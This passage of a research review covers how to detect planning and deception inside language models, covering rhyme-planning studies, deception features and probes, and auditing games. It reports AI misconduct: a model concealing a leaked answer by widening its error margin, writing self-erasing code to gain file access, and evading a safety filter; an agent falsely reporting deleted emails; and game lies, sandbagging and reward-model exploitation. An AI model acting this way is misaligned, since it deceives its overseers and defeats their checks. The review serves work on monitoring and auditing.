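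Tests in Chinese provided better evidence of a missing component. Chinese puts measure words between numbers and nouns, much as English speakers say "four head of cattle". The researchers replaced the planning features for one sentence's noun with those for another's. In the most successful case, the model then produced the other sentence's measure word 52% of the time. Yet many of the circuits had no feature that promoted that particular measure word.

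When the researchers kept later features and layers from responding to the change, its effect fell by about half. Later layers were therefore helping to turn the planned noun into a measure word, even though the transcoders often had no feature for that step. The test could detect the step without finding a feature with the right label because it compared the change's effect on the output with and without those later responses.

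### Rhymes split into sounds

For a closer comparison with the Haiku study, Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme, or about 80% if matching vowels also counted as a rhyme.

In the larger models, features that recognize the approaching end of a line were important. They caused the models to attend to the end of the first line, where they picked up information about the rhyme. The models usually planned a sound rather than a particular word, so the researchers could not use the planned-word rule.

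They could not simply look for a feature for each rhyme either. The models represented an ending such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final "d". The tokens that most activated these features were often fragments of words, with several spellings of the same sound. The researchers therefore wrote another rule, based on the ten tokens that activated each feature most:

1. All ten must be shorter than five characters.
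2. No word can account for more than five of them.
3. At least seven must start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant.

After checking the results by hand, they judged that the rule had fairly high precision but only moderate recall. They gave no figures for either. For example, a feature that fires most strongly on "afraid" and "parade" would fail the length test and be missed, even if it represents the right vowel.

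The researchers then tried to change the rhyme at the end of the first line by multiplying the original rhyme features by −3 and adding the features from a couplet with a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The two largest models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Even the best model normally rhymed only about 60% of the time, so this is good evidence of forward planning.

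Evidence of backward planning was much weaker. The researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering. They then steered the model toward the new rhyme and had it complete each line. If the model had written the steered line to suit the new rhyme, it should have been more likely to produce that rhyme after the steered line than after the original. It was about equally likely to produce it after either line.

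Steering still changed the middle of the line, and in the two largest models the effect was larger than that of random sampling. But those changes did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models did not show strong backward planning for couplets.

The rule's moderate recall makes this conclusion less certain. Steering changed only the features the rule selected, so any planning features it missed could still have represented the original rhyme. Replacing those as well might have changed the line more.

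Some circuits in the largest model contained features for a specific upcoming word. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in simple stories, the models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase, such as "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of attempts produced the chosen word in a coherent sentence adapted to fit it.

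### Rhymes that probes can read

In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui looked for rhyme plans without using features or labels. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict which rhyming word a model would write, and tested the probes on 200 other couplets.

In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break were clearly more accurate than probes at the first token of the second line. The difference was clear in every Gemma-3 model and grew with size, from 0.11 with one billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. This pattern could mean that large models commonly plan their rhymes at the line break, or only that the line break contains information about the rhyme because it attends to the word before it.

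Patching can distinguish these possibilities. Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the model's state at one position from the "fear" line into the "fright" line, then counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the model ended its line with "someone would appear". The table gives the results for the largest model in each family, with every layer patched at once.

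| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Around layer 30 in this model, patching the last word stopped working and patching the line break started working. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% when the researchers patched layer 33 alone.

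The other models seem to have taken the rhyme from the last word of the first line. They may still have planned, since the experiment tested where a model gets the rhyme, not when it chooses the rhyming word. The results at the last word do not show planning either, because changing "fright" to "fear" would change the rhyme even if the model improvised.

### Five heads that work together

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They replaced the output of one head at a time in layers 27 to 45. No replacement had a measurable effect, so the mechanism seemed to be spread across many components.

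They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word of the first line. The top three put at least 95% of their attention there. Patching the top heads together gave a very different result.

| What the researchers replaced at the line break | Lines with the new rhyme |
|---|---|
| Any one head | No measurable effect |
| The top three heads | Close to 0% |
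| The top five heads | 46% |
| The top five heads, using path patching | 57% |
| The top 15 heads, using path patching | 32% |
| The whole state at layer 33 | 63% |

Path patching isolates information that travels along one route. The researchers changed only the state at the last word, recorded each head's resulting output at the line break, and then inserted those outputs into an ordinary run of the model. Patching the five heads this way produced 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. Patching random sets of heads or MLP layers had no effect.

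The mechanism was therefore sparse, even though no single head had revealed it. Ranking by attention worked because the researchers already knew where the rhyme information came from and where it was going. They needed that knowledge to choose which attention weights to compare.

The heads may still have small individual effects. The researchers counted only lines that switched to the new rhyme, so they could have missed a small increase in the new rhyme's probability.

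The exact percentages are also uncertain because they come from five pairs of prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task and that inserting a plan into a model may exaggerate how much the model normally relies on it.

### Different tests, different verdicts

Whether a model seems to plan depends heavily on the test. In January 2026, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reported that all 23 models they studied showed signs of planning, including some with only one billion parameters. They used a steering vector that required no labeled features:

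$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\bar{x}_{\text{old}}$ is the model's average internal state at one token in lines with the old rhyme, and $\bar{x}_{\text{new}}$ is the average in lines with the new rhyme. Adding $s$ at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui's.

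To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second. They asked the model to complete what remained, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model had written this line to lead up to a rhyme with "brick", it should still tend to choose a word such as "trick". All 23 models chose the original rhyme more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models chose that rhyme at similar rates.

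This seems to conflict with the finding that Qwen3 models showed little backward planning. The steering method may explain the difference. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering toward the new rhyme while the model completed each line, which may have made the rhyme so easy to produce that small differences between the lines did not matter. Their steering also changed only the features their rule found, while a difference of averages can include changes that no rule has identified.

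Maar and colleagues' test has a different weakness, because a high score could come from the poem's subject instead of a planned rhyme. Lines that rhyme with "night" may tend to be about darkness and stars, and a second line on the same subject could make "light" more likely without any planning. The steering vector could also carry some of this subject matter.

Their results also suggest that models often plan a sound without choosing a word. Steering specifically toward "night" or "light" changed that word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Steering toward a group of rhyming words was more effective. A search for features of the final word could therefore miss a rhyme plan.

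In Gemma2 9B, the researchers found two attention heads that seemed to carry much of the plan. Replacing their outputs with those from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. In Gemma3 27B, the researchers blocked attention to parts of the first line. The model could still rhyme if it could attend to either the last word or the line break, but not if both were blocked, so each route can back up the other.

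Maar and colleagues also confirmed that the choice between "a" and "an" can depend on a later word. When they steered answers from a noun such as "eye" towards "heart", all 23 models used "an" less and "a" more.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test and got fewer positive results. The test required a feature that promoted a specific future token. Suppressing that feature also had to change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the planned one, and remove the planned token from the output.

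They gave Gemma-2-2B the same line about the carrot, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met all the conditions, so they concluded that the model had improvised. The model might have failed this test even if it had planned for a group of rhyming words, because the test only detects plans for a particular token.

The same model did seem to plan when writing code. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which required the index "1" near the end of the line. A feature that promoted "1" was active several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed.

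Nainani and colleagues tested 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In some ambiguous cases, the planned token already appeared in the prompt, so the model might have been copying it. In others, suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

Setting these cases aside is reasonable in a study that needs clear examples, but it would be risky in an audit, because a model's goal may well involve something the prompt mentions. The method also starts with a set of features that accounts for at least 60% of the model's prediction, and this set could leave out part of a plan. The researchers believe that this step keeps almost all the genuine cases, but they had no complete list of plans to check it against.

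### Searching for plans in code and recipes

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) also looked for planning features in small models. "Prolepsis" is his term for a model committing to an answer early and never correcting it. He compared each feature's output direction with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. In one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, 287 of 425,984 features were closest to a clear English word. He used a pronouncing dictionary to sort 98 words into 35 rhyme groups.

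He then searched a larger transcoder, with about 2.5 million features, for vocabulary from programming and cooking. He found 1,883 matches for code and 628 for cooking, but all were false positives. For example, features for "long" were about length instead of a type of number, and features for "stock" were about the stock market. Neither subject had groups of features comparable to those for rhymes.

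Jacopin cautions that this does not mean the model cannot plan in these areas. Using a different dictionary of features, Nainani and colleagues found apparent plans in code written by the same model. The planned tokens included "1", "2" and "sort". A search for the names of data types would miss these, because they are ordinary numbers and words that become part of a plan only in a particular program.

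In July 2026, Jacopin substantially revised the paper, having originally claimed to replicate the Haiku study by finding a "planning site" in small models. According to the correction, this site was the last token of the prompt, whereas the site in Haiku was the line break. Later experiments showed that changing the line break had no causal effect in these small models.

In one test, the prompt ended with "And found a hidden passage", just before the rhyming word. Injecting a feature for "around" at the last token gave that word a probability of 46%, while injecting it elsewhere gave about one in 20 million. But "around" would be the next word, so this is not forward planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

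The correction also narrows a claim that planning is visible only with cross-layer transcoders. Six other methods had failed in Jacopin's tests, but Maar and colleagues succeeded with simple steering vectors. Jacopin counted a success only if the target word became the model's top choice, which could hide smaller effects.

He also found that an exploratory analysis had read the model's state at the wrong point, which made its reported feature activations meaningless. None of the paper's causal results depended on that analysis. The revised paper treats its proposed minimum depth for planning as a hypothesis and relabels some figures that had mixed individual results with the best result from many tests.

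### Plans with no target word

These studies all looked for plans with a recognizable endpoint, such as a word, a sound or a piece of code. We can only infer whether their methods would find a goal that a model pursues over many steps.

Suppose a model manages a company's email and secretly favors one supplier. It might praise that supplier in one message, delay a rival's invoice in another, and leave a price out of a report. No particular word would complete this plan, so there would be no word for the planned-word rule to look for and no future token for Nainani and colleagues' test to remove. Finding features for the supplier's name would reveal little, because they would also be active during honest work.

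Such plans may still be detectable. Rhymes also lack a single target word, and Hanna and Ameisen found some of the relevant features by writing a new rule. But they knew which sounds to look for and could easily check whether the model had rhymed. An auditor may not know what a hidden goal is or which actions serve it.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from an action instead of a word, for example by asking why a model refused a request or made a particular suggestion. An investigator would first find a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to the action. They could do this by training a probe, or by subtracting the model's average state when it does not take the action from its average state when it does. They would then check that this direction affects the model's behavior and trace which features contribute to the direction.

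The calculation is similar to the one for words. If $d$ is the chosen direction and $x$ is the model's state, the target is $d \cdot x$. For a feature with activation $z_i$ that writes in direction $w_i$, the direct contribution is

$$c_i = z_i\,(w_i \cdot g) ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the target at the point where the feature writes. To explain a word, researchers base $d$ on that word's output vector. To explain an action, they would use the action's direction instead. They could then repeat the calculation for the features that contribute most, to find out what activated them.

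This would select features by their effects, whether or not their labels matched the goal. But the choice of direction would become a new selection criterion. If refusals in the examples were usually polite, for instance, the direction might partly represent politeness. Researchers would also need enough examples of the action to find its direction, and a model might pursue the same goal through many actions.

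The method also holds the model's attention fixed, so it does not explain why a head reads from one place instead of another, which was an important part of the rhyming mechanism. In a separate experiment on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features that detect the approaching end of a line. In all but the smallest model, fewer than 20% of the new lines rhymed. Tracing with attention fixed would not have revealed this effect. Hanna and Ameisen present tracing from actions as future work and did not test it on a hidden goal.

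## Deception features chosen by label and deception probes

An auditor who wants to know whether a model is lying has no target word to trace, but must still choose an internal signal to watch. Researchers have mostly either searched the auto-labels of an SAE's features for words such as "deception" or trained a probe to distinguish the model's internal states under honest and dishonest instructions. A label search is a surface criterion. A probe needs no auto-labels, but it depends on the kind of dishonesty in its training examples.

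### A game that rewards lying

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested the label search on clear-cut lies, using an adapted version of Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden roles. Each model received a ready-made transcript that ended in the sixth round. The model was secretly the leader of the Fascists and would win if the other players elected it president. Two players demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules prohibited lying in speeches, but also stated that nobody could detect a lie and that the new president could pardon it.

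All 38 models lied at least once, but even a model that lies in only 20% of games has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten. Grok 3 lied in two of its ten trials, while the strongest models lied in every trial. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. The prompt told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the researchers make no claim about how often models lie spontaneously. The game still produced enough obvious lies to test the label search.

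The researchers then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, for features whose labels contained words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". Only one of the features they examined, labeled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably when the model lied. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not fire in most of the examples. They also did not fire on selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which a simulated stock trader hid its use of inside information from its manager.

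The label search may have partly succeeded with the secrecy feature. But the game is about secret roles, so the feature might fire just as strongly when a player tells the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that future work needs more control conditions.

They also tried to stop the lying by steering more than 100 hand-picked features in Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties. The model kept claiming to be a snail whether they turned features such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way down or all the way up. The steering tool itself worked, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

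There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but it badly damaged the model's coherence.
- Maximizing a feature labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest.
- Maximizing "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.

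A search for "deception" would not return the last of these labels. But with more than 100 features tested, a single odd result could be due to chance.

The researchers call these findings preliminary. They had no computing budget, tested only a few SAEs, and mostly steered features one at a time, which cannot rule out a mechanism spread across many features.

### Trading, refusing and lying

In the second half of the study, the researchers ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found a trade without making it, and refusals, which included everything else. They then ranked features by the difference between their average activations in the two main groups:

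$$|\bar{a}_{\text{trade}} - \bar{a}_{\text{refuse}}|$$

In plots of the features' activity, trades and refusals formed separate clusters. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that unlabeled activations contain a useful signal even where labeled deception features fail.

But this experiment counted a response as "engagement" if the model made the trade, whether or not it lied, and a refusal could also be dishonest. So the experiment did not compare lies with honest answers. In the earlier stock-trader experiment, the deception came after the trade, when the model hid its real reason for trading from its manager.

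The top features were labeled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", which also suggests a simpler explanation. A model has to write a quantity and a trading command to place an order but not to refuse, so these features would probably separate legal trades from refusals just as well.

Some of the differences could also be due to chance, since about 65 of roughly 65,000 features would differ between random groups at the 0.1% significance level. A better test would use some of the prompts to choose features and the rest to check them, and it would include honest trades and dishonest refusals.

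### Why a deception feature might stay silent

The silent features in the first half of the study have at least four possible explanations.

**The labels may be wrong.** The dictionary may contain a feature that is active when the model lies but is labeled something like "formal declarations". A search for "deception" would then miss it and return the wrong features.

**The features represent lying as a topic.** Labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and texts about deception are often news reports or stories about liars. The sentence "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention deception, even when it is a lie. A feature could therefore correctly represent betrayal as a topic but play no role when the model itself betrays someone.

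**The mechanism is distributed.** Many features might each contribute a little, as the heads behind some of the behaviors in earlier sections do.

**There may be no distinct mechanism.** The model may work out which answer will win the election and give that answer, using the same components whether or not the answer is true. It would still be lying when the answer is false, but there would be no "deception" component to find.

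The dictionary might also lack the feature altogether. The Gemma Scope dictionary in this study had only about 16,000 features.

A modified version of the game could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the model is sometimes a Liberal and sometimes a Fascist, and the voters are sometimes mostly Liberals and sometimes mostly Fascists. To win, the model should always claim to belong to the majority's party. It lies only when that isn't its own party.

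| Role | Claim | Lie? | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Liberal | No | $a_{LL}$ |
| Liberal | Fascist | Yes | $a_{LF}$ |
| Fascist | Liberal | Yes | $a_{FL}$ |
| Fascist | Fascist | No | $a_{FF}$ |

The score for each feature would be

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_{LF} + a_{FL} - a_{LL} - a_{FF}\right) .$$

If a feature's activation rises by 3 when the model is a Fascist and by 2 when it claims to be a Liberal, its four activations are 2, 0, 5 and 3, and $C$ is zero. If a feature's activation is 4 during both kinds of lie and 0 otherwise, $C$ is 4. Like neuron C in the task with two rules and two tones, the second feature would look untuned to a researcher who checked only the role or only the claim.

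A high $C$ could still mean that the feature represents a difference between the model's party and the voters' party. The test therefore also needs games in which a Fascist admits the truth to Liberal voters, because the explanations make different predictions for those games.

| Explanation | What the test should find |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | A few features with unrelated labels have a high $C$, and suppressing them reduces lying |
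| Topic of lying | Features labeled "deception" fire when the model honestly summarizes a story about a liar, but have a low $C$ |
| Distributed mechanism | No single feature has much effect, but suppressing a large group reduces lying in games that researchers did not use to choose the group |
| No distinct mechanism | Any group whose suppression reduces lying disrupts honest play about equally |
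| Missing feature | No group of features works, but a direction in the residual stream does |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The fourth would be especially hard to establish because the evidence for it would be a null result.

### Concealment features that did respond

In some other cases, features with labels related to concealment were active when the model was concealing something. The best examples come from Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers examined two transcripts in which earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then covered it up.

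In one case, the model was told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task, but it ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and privileged information activated strongly. The model submitted the leaked number but widened its margin of error, reasoning that this should look "tight but not implausibly tight". At that point, features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active.

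In the other transcript, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It wrote code that gave it access, and the code then erased itself. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions fired as the model wrote the line that activated the exploit, and features for strategic manipulation fired during the cleanup.

These cases show that labeled features can respond when a model conceals something, not only when it reads about concealment. They do not show how reliably this happens, because Anthropic chose the episodes first and then looked for features active in them. The model had also described its plan as "sneaky" and reasoned openly about how its answer would look, so features for the topic of concealment could have been responding to its own words.

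A third episode partly avoids this problem. A safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting in a script, so the model planned to have the user add it later. Secrecy features fired even though the text did not mention concealment. But other evidence suggested that the model represented its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking an attempt to get around a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong.

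The same report gives a reason to be careful with steering tests. When the model was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use, both raising and lowering a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the behavior. Lowering it made the model use ordinary methods instead, while raising it made the model stop and refuse, apparently because the feature also carries a negative connotation. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behavior more common and a larger one made it less common. A test only at the extremes, like those DeLeeuw and colleagues describe, could therefore miss an effect in between.

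Anthropic also found influences on behavior that a search for alarming labels would miss. Steering an earlier version of the model toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. Steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. The steering directions came from work on representations of emotion, and the researchers found the effect because they tested a wide range of candidates.

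Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, chose features using both labels and a causal test. They gave Qwen3-4B a random string, told it that the string "needs to stay hidden", and had a user ask for it. They traced connections from words such as "hidden" and "private" to features with labels related to concealment. They kept only the 112 features for which steering changed whether the model revealed the string.

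Steering the ten most common of these features downward made the model reveal the string on every prompt where it had withheld it. Steering just the two labeled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information" had the same effect. Other pairs from the top ten worked 45.8% of the time on average.

The two studies tested different behaviors, so this result may not contradict the failed steering in the Secret Agenda game. The Qwen model was following an explicit instruction to keep a secret, and steering may have made it disregard that instruction. The intervention was also extreme, since Lim and colleagues subtracted five times a feature's activation, reversing its sign and quadrupling its magnitude. Steering the ten features upward, which should have increased secrecy, made the model reveal the string on half of the prompts where it had originally withheld it. Part of the effect may therefore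 come from disrupting the model.

Researchers can also find features without labels, by comparing activations under different instructions. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) selected the two SAE features in each layer whose activations differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions. Some were almost always active under one instruction and inactive under the other, which is evidence against a fully distributed signal. But these features may represent the instruction itself, and might not activate when a model decides to lie without being told to.

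### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Deception probes commonly start from the same kind of contrast. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest person, and feed it a factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, as if it were the model's own reply.
2. Repeat this with the same statement, but tell the model to pretend to be a deceptive person.
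3. Record the residual stream at each token of the reply except the last five, so that the probe cannot learn whether the finished statement is true.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell which instruction the model received.

To test a new reply, the researchers average its internal states into one vector $\bar{h}$ and calculate

$$s = w \cdot \bar{h} + b ,$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from training. A high $s$ suggests deception. The reply is the same under both instructions, so the probe learns what an instruction to deceive does to the model's state. It never needs an example of the model choosing to lie.

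Researchers usually evaluate these probes by AUC (also called AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a probe with an AUC below 0.5 tends to score honest replies higher than lies.

With the standard instructions, a probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to misstate facts it knew. Its average AUC over ten data sets was 0.689.

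Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices most affected their performance. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation, while the layer, the factual statements and the choice of tokens each accounted for less than 3%. The instructions mattered about as much in Llama 3.3 70B.

They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. The single probe that did best on a validation set raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each data set raised it to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on the test data. In a fairer test, they generated new examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three in eight of 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance.

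In one example, the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation. When it truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX, the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on "overt lies" did not. The standard probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction. It may be responding to role-playing or to a conflict between honesty and a role, which often accompany deception but are not the same thing.

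Probes trained on part of the same data set they were tested on had an AUC of at least 0.993 for nine of the ten data sets. The internal states therefore contain information that separates the lies from the honest replies, but this information differs between data sets, and a probe trained on one kind of deception can miss another. Some of the information may be about topic or wording, as in the insider-trading experiment.

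### Lies that use the same words as honest answers

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) can be used to test probes on lies that look exactly like honest replies. It contains 72,863 responses from four models, in seven data sets. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when nothing induces it to lie.

In the hardest data set, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, such as one about biological weapons, although it answers the question correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's standard probe had an AUC of 0.12 on these lies in Llama 3.3 70B, which means it usually rated them as less deceptive than honest answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found the same reversal in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Several kinds of probe trained on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on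 the false denials. A probe trained on half of the false-denial data scored about 0.95 on the other half.

Training on a mixture of the three kinds of lie did not give the best result on any data set, and its results were often among the worst. A larger variety of training examples may therefore not fix the problem.

Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on SAE features instead of the raw internal state, using Gemma 2 27B and a dictionary of 131,072 features. The results were about the same. With training and testing on the same data set, the AUC on false denials was 0.76 with SAE features and 0.79 with the raw internal state. So the dictionary had kept most of the relevant information in this case, even if no feature had an obvious label for it. This counts against the explanation that a dictionary of this size lacks the necessary information.

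The reversed scores depend heavily on the layer. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark's method to train probes at two layers of Llama 3.3 70B. On false denials, the AUC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

The second number looks excellent, but the words of the reply alone do almost as well. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge. Only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies are, because the model usually admits knowing the answer. A detector that simply flagged every denial would have an AUC of

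$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{125}{139} - \frac{135}{2000}\right) \approx 0.916 .$$

To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were true. They tested directions computed as the model's average state while it played deceptive characters minus its average state while it played honest ones. Three such directions had AUCs of 0.712 to 0.721. These scores are within the range expected by chance, since the best 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. One of the three had averaged 0.899 over the full range of lies in the benchmark.

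They also built a direction without examples of chosen deception. They asked the model 60 easy questions and 60 that nobody could answer, and followed each with the same scripted denial. The direction is the difference between the model's average states on the two sets, and it represents whether the model knows the answer. On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793.

For this type of lie, then, a signal for knowledge was more useful than a general signal for deceptive roles, as the "no distinct mechanism" explanation would predict. The model might represent the answer internally and produce an ordinary denial, with no separate component for lying. An auditor would then have to compare that internal answer with the model's output.

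The evidence for this is limited. The lies and true denials were answers to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions' subjects. The ordinary supervised probe at the same layer did about as well, with an AUC of 0.779. The knowledge direction also worked in Mistral, but only barely in Qwen2.5-72B. In Gemma 3 27B, with only 34 lies to test, it did no better than random directions. In Mistral, one of the directions based on deceptive characters also beat the random ones.

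### Probes that transfer well

Other studies have found probes that work far beyond their training data. Natarajan and colleagues cite a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) that used the same standard instructions. It had an AUC above 0.96 on concealed insider trading and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the same method scored only 0.518 on sandbagging, so a method that works in one model may not work in another.

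*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies by one family of models detected lies by two others, after each internal state was converted into a description of its similarity to 48 shared reference examples. A probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUC of 1.000. These results suggest that instructed lies have a lot in common across models and languages. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and all of them lied because the researchers told them to.

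Auditors are more interested in lies that nobody requested than in lies a model was instructed to tell. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous cases, the prompt gave the model an incentive to deceive but didn't instruct it to, and another AI model judged whether it had deceived.

| Training examples | Test examples | AUC |
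|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |

Transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception, the direction auditors usually need, was good but weaker. Transfer failed when the probe also had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples recognized 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions, and classed most of the rest as honest or as the other type.

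Luikham also found that steering worked best with directions taken from a token where a probe could hardly detect spontaneous deception. At this token, the last of the prompt, the probe's AUC was 0.604. A direction taken there from instructed deception turned about 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, compared with 35% for random directions. A researcher who used probe accuracy to decide which states to study would have dismissed the token most useful for steering.

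If steering along random directions can stop a third of fabrications, a study that reports only the effect of steering a "deception" feature has not shown that the feature has more effect than a random direction.

### A high AUC and few catches

A probe that usually scores lies above honest answers can still catch few of them when few false alarms are allowed. On the false-denial data from Llama, Al Zami and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.936 but caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which allows false alarms on 1% of replies to ordinary requests. The lies usually scored higher than honest answers to dangerous questions, but they all scored below the threshold set on ordinary replies.

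In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. Each task included a pressure, such as a failing tool or an order from someone in authority. Another AI model checked what the agent told the user against the record of the agent's actions. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of search requests and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the right ones.

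Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a misleading report in 24.8% of the runs that the judge could classify. Claude Opus 5 did so in none of 472 runs. The judge assessed the reports, not intent, so some of the misleading reports may have been careless mistakes.

The researchers replayed transcripts from Gemini models through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on that model's internal states to detect false claims. The probe had an AUC of 0.979. How many of the 37 deceptive runs it caught depended strongly on the threshold.

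| False alarms per honest turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs, since $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$, and a rate of 5% would flag about 56%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower these figures, but catching every deceptive run could still require checking a large share of the honest ones.

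Only two of the deceptive runs in this test involved anything other than a false claim, so the results are weak evidence about concealment or evasive wording. The probe also used GLM's internal states as GLM processed another model's transcript. It may have learned to recognize a report that contradicts the record, which would be useful for monitoring. But it could not detect a lie when the transcript contained no evidence of it, because it had no access to the internal states of the model that lied.

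## Audits of models with hidden behaviors

Researchers who train deception probes have examples of deception, and researchers who look for planned rhymes know which rhyme to expect. An auditor looking for hidden or unintended behavior may have no examples and not know what to expect. An audit could miss a deception mechanism that doesn't activate the features labeled as deception, or a plan with no target word, but these possibilities don't show how often audits fail. To measure that, researchers run auditing games, in which they train an unusual behavior into a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it.

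### Features as leads

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four research teams that investigated the model discovered its objective, with help from SAEs.

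Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes AI agents replaying the game. In one run, an agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Single agents solved the game 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings solved it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning.

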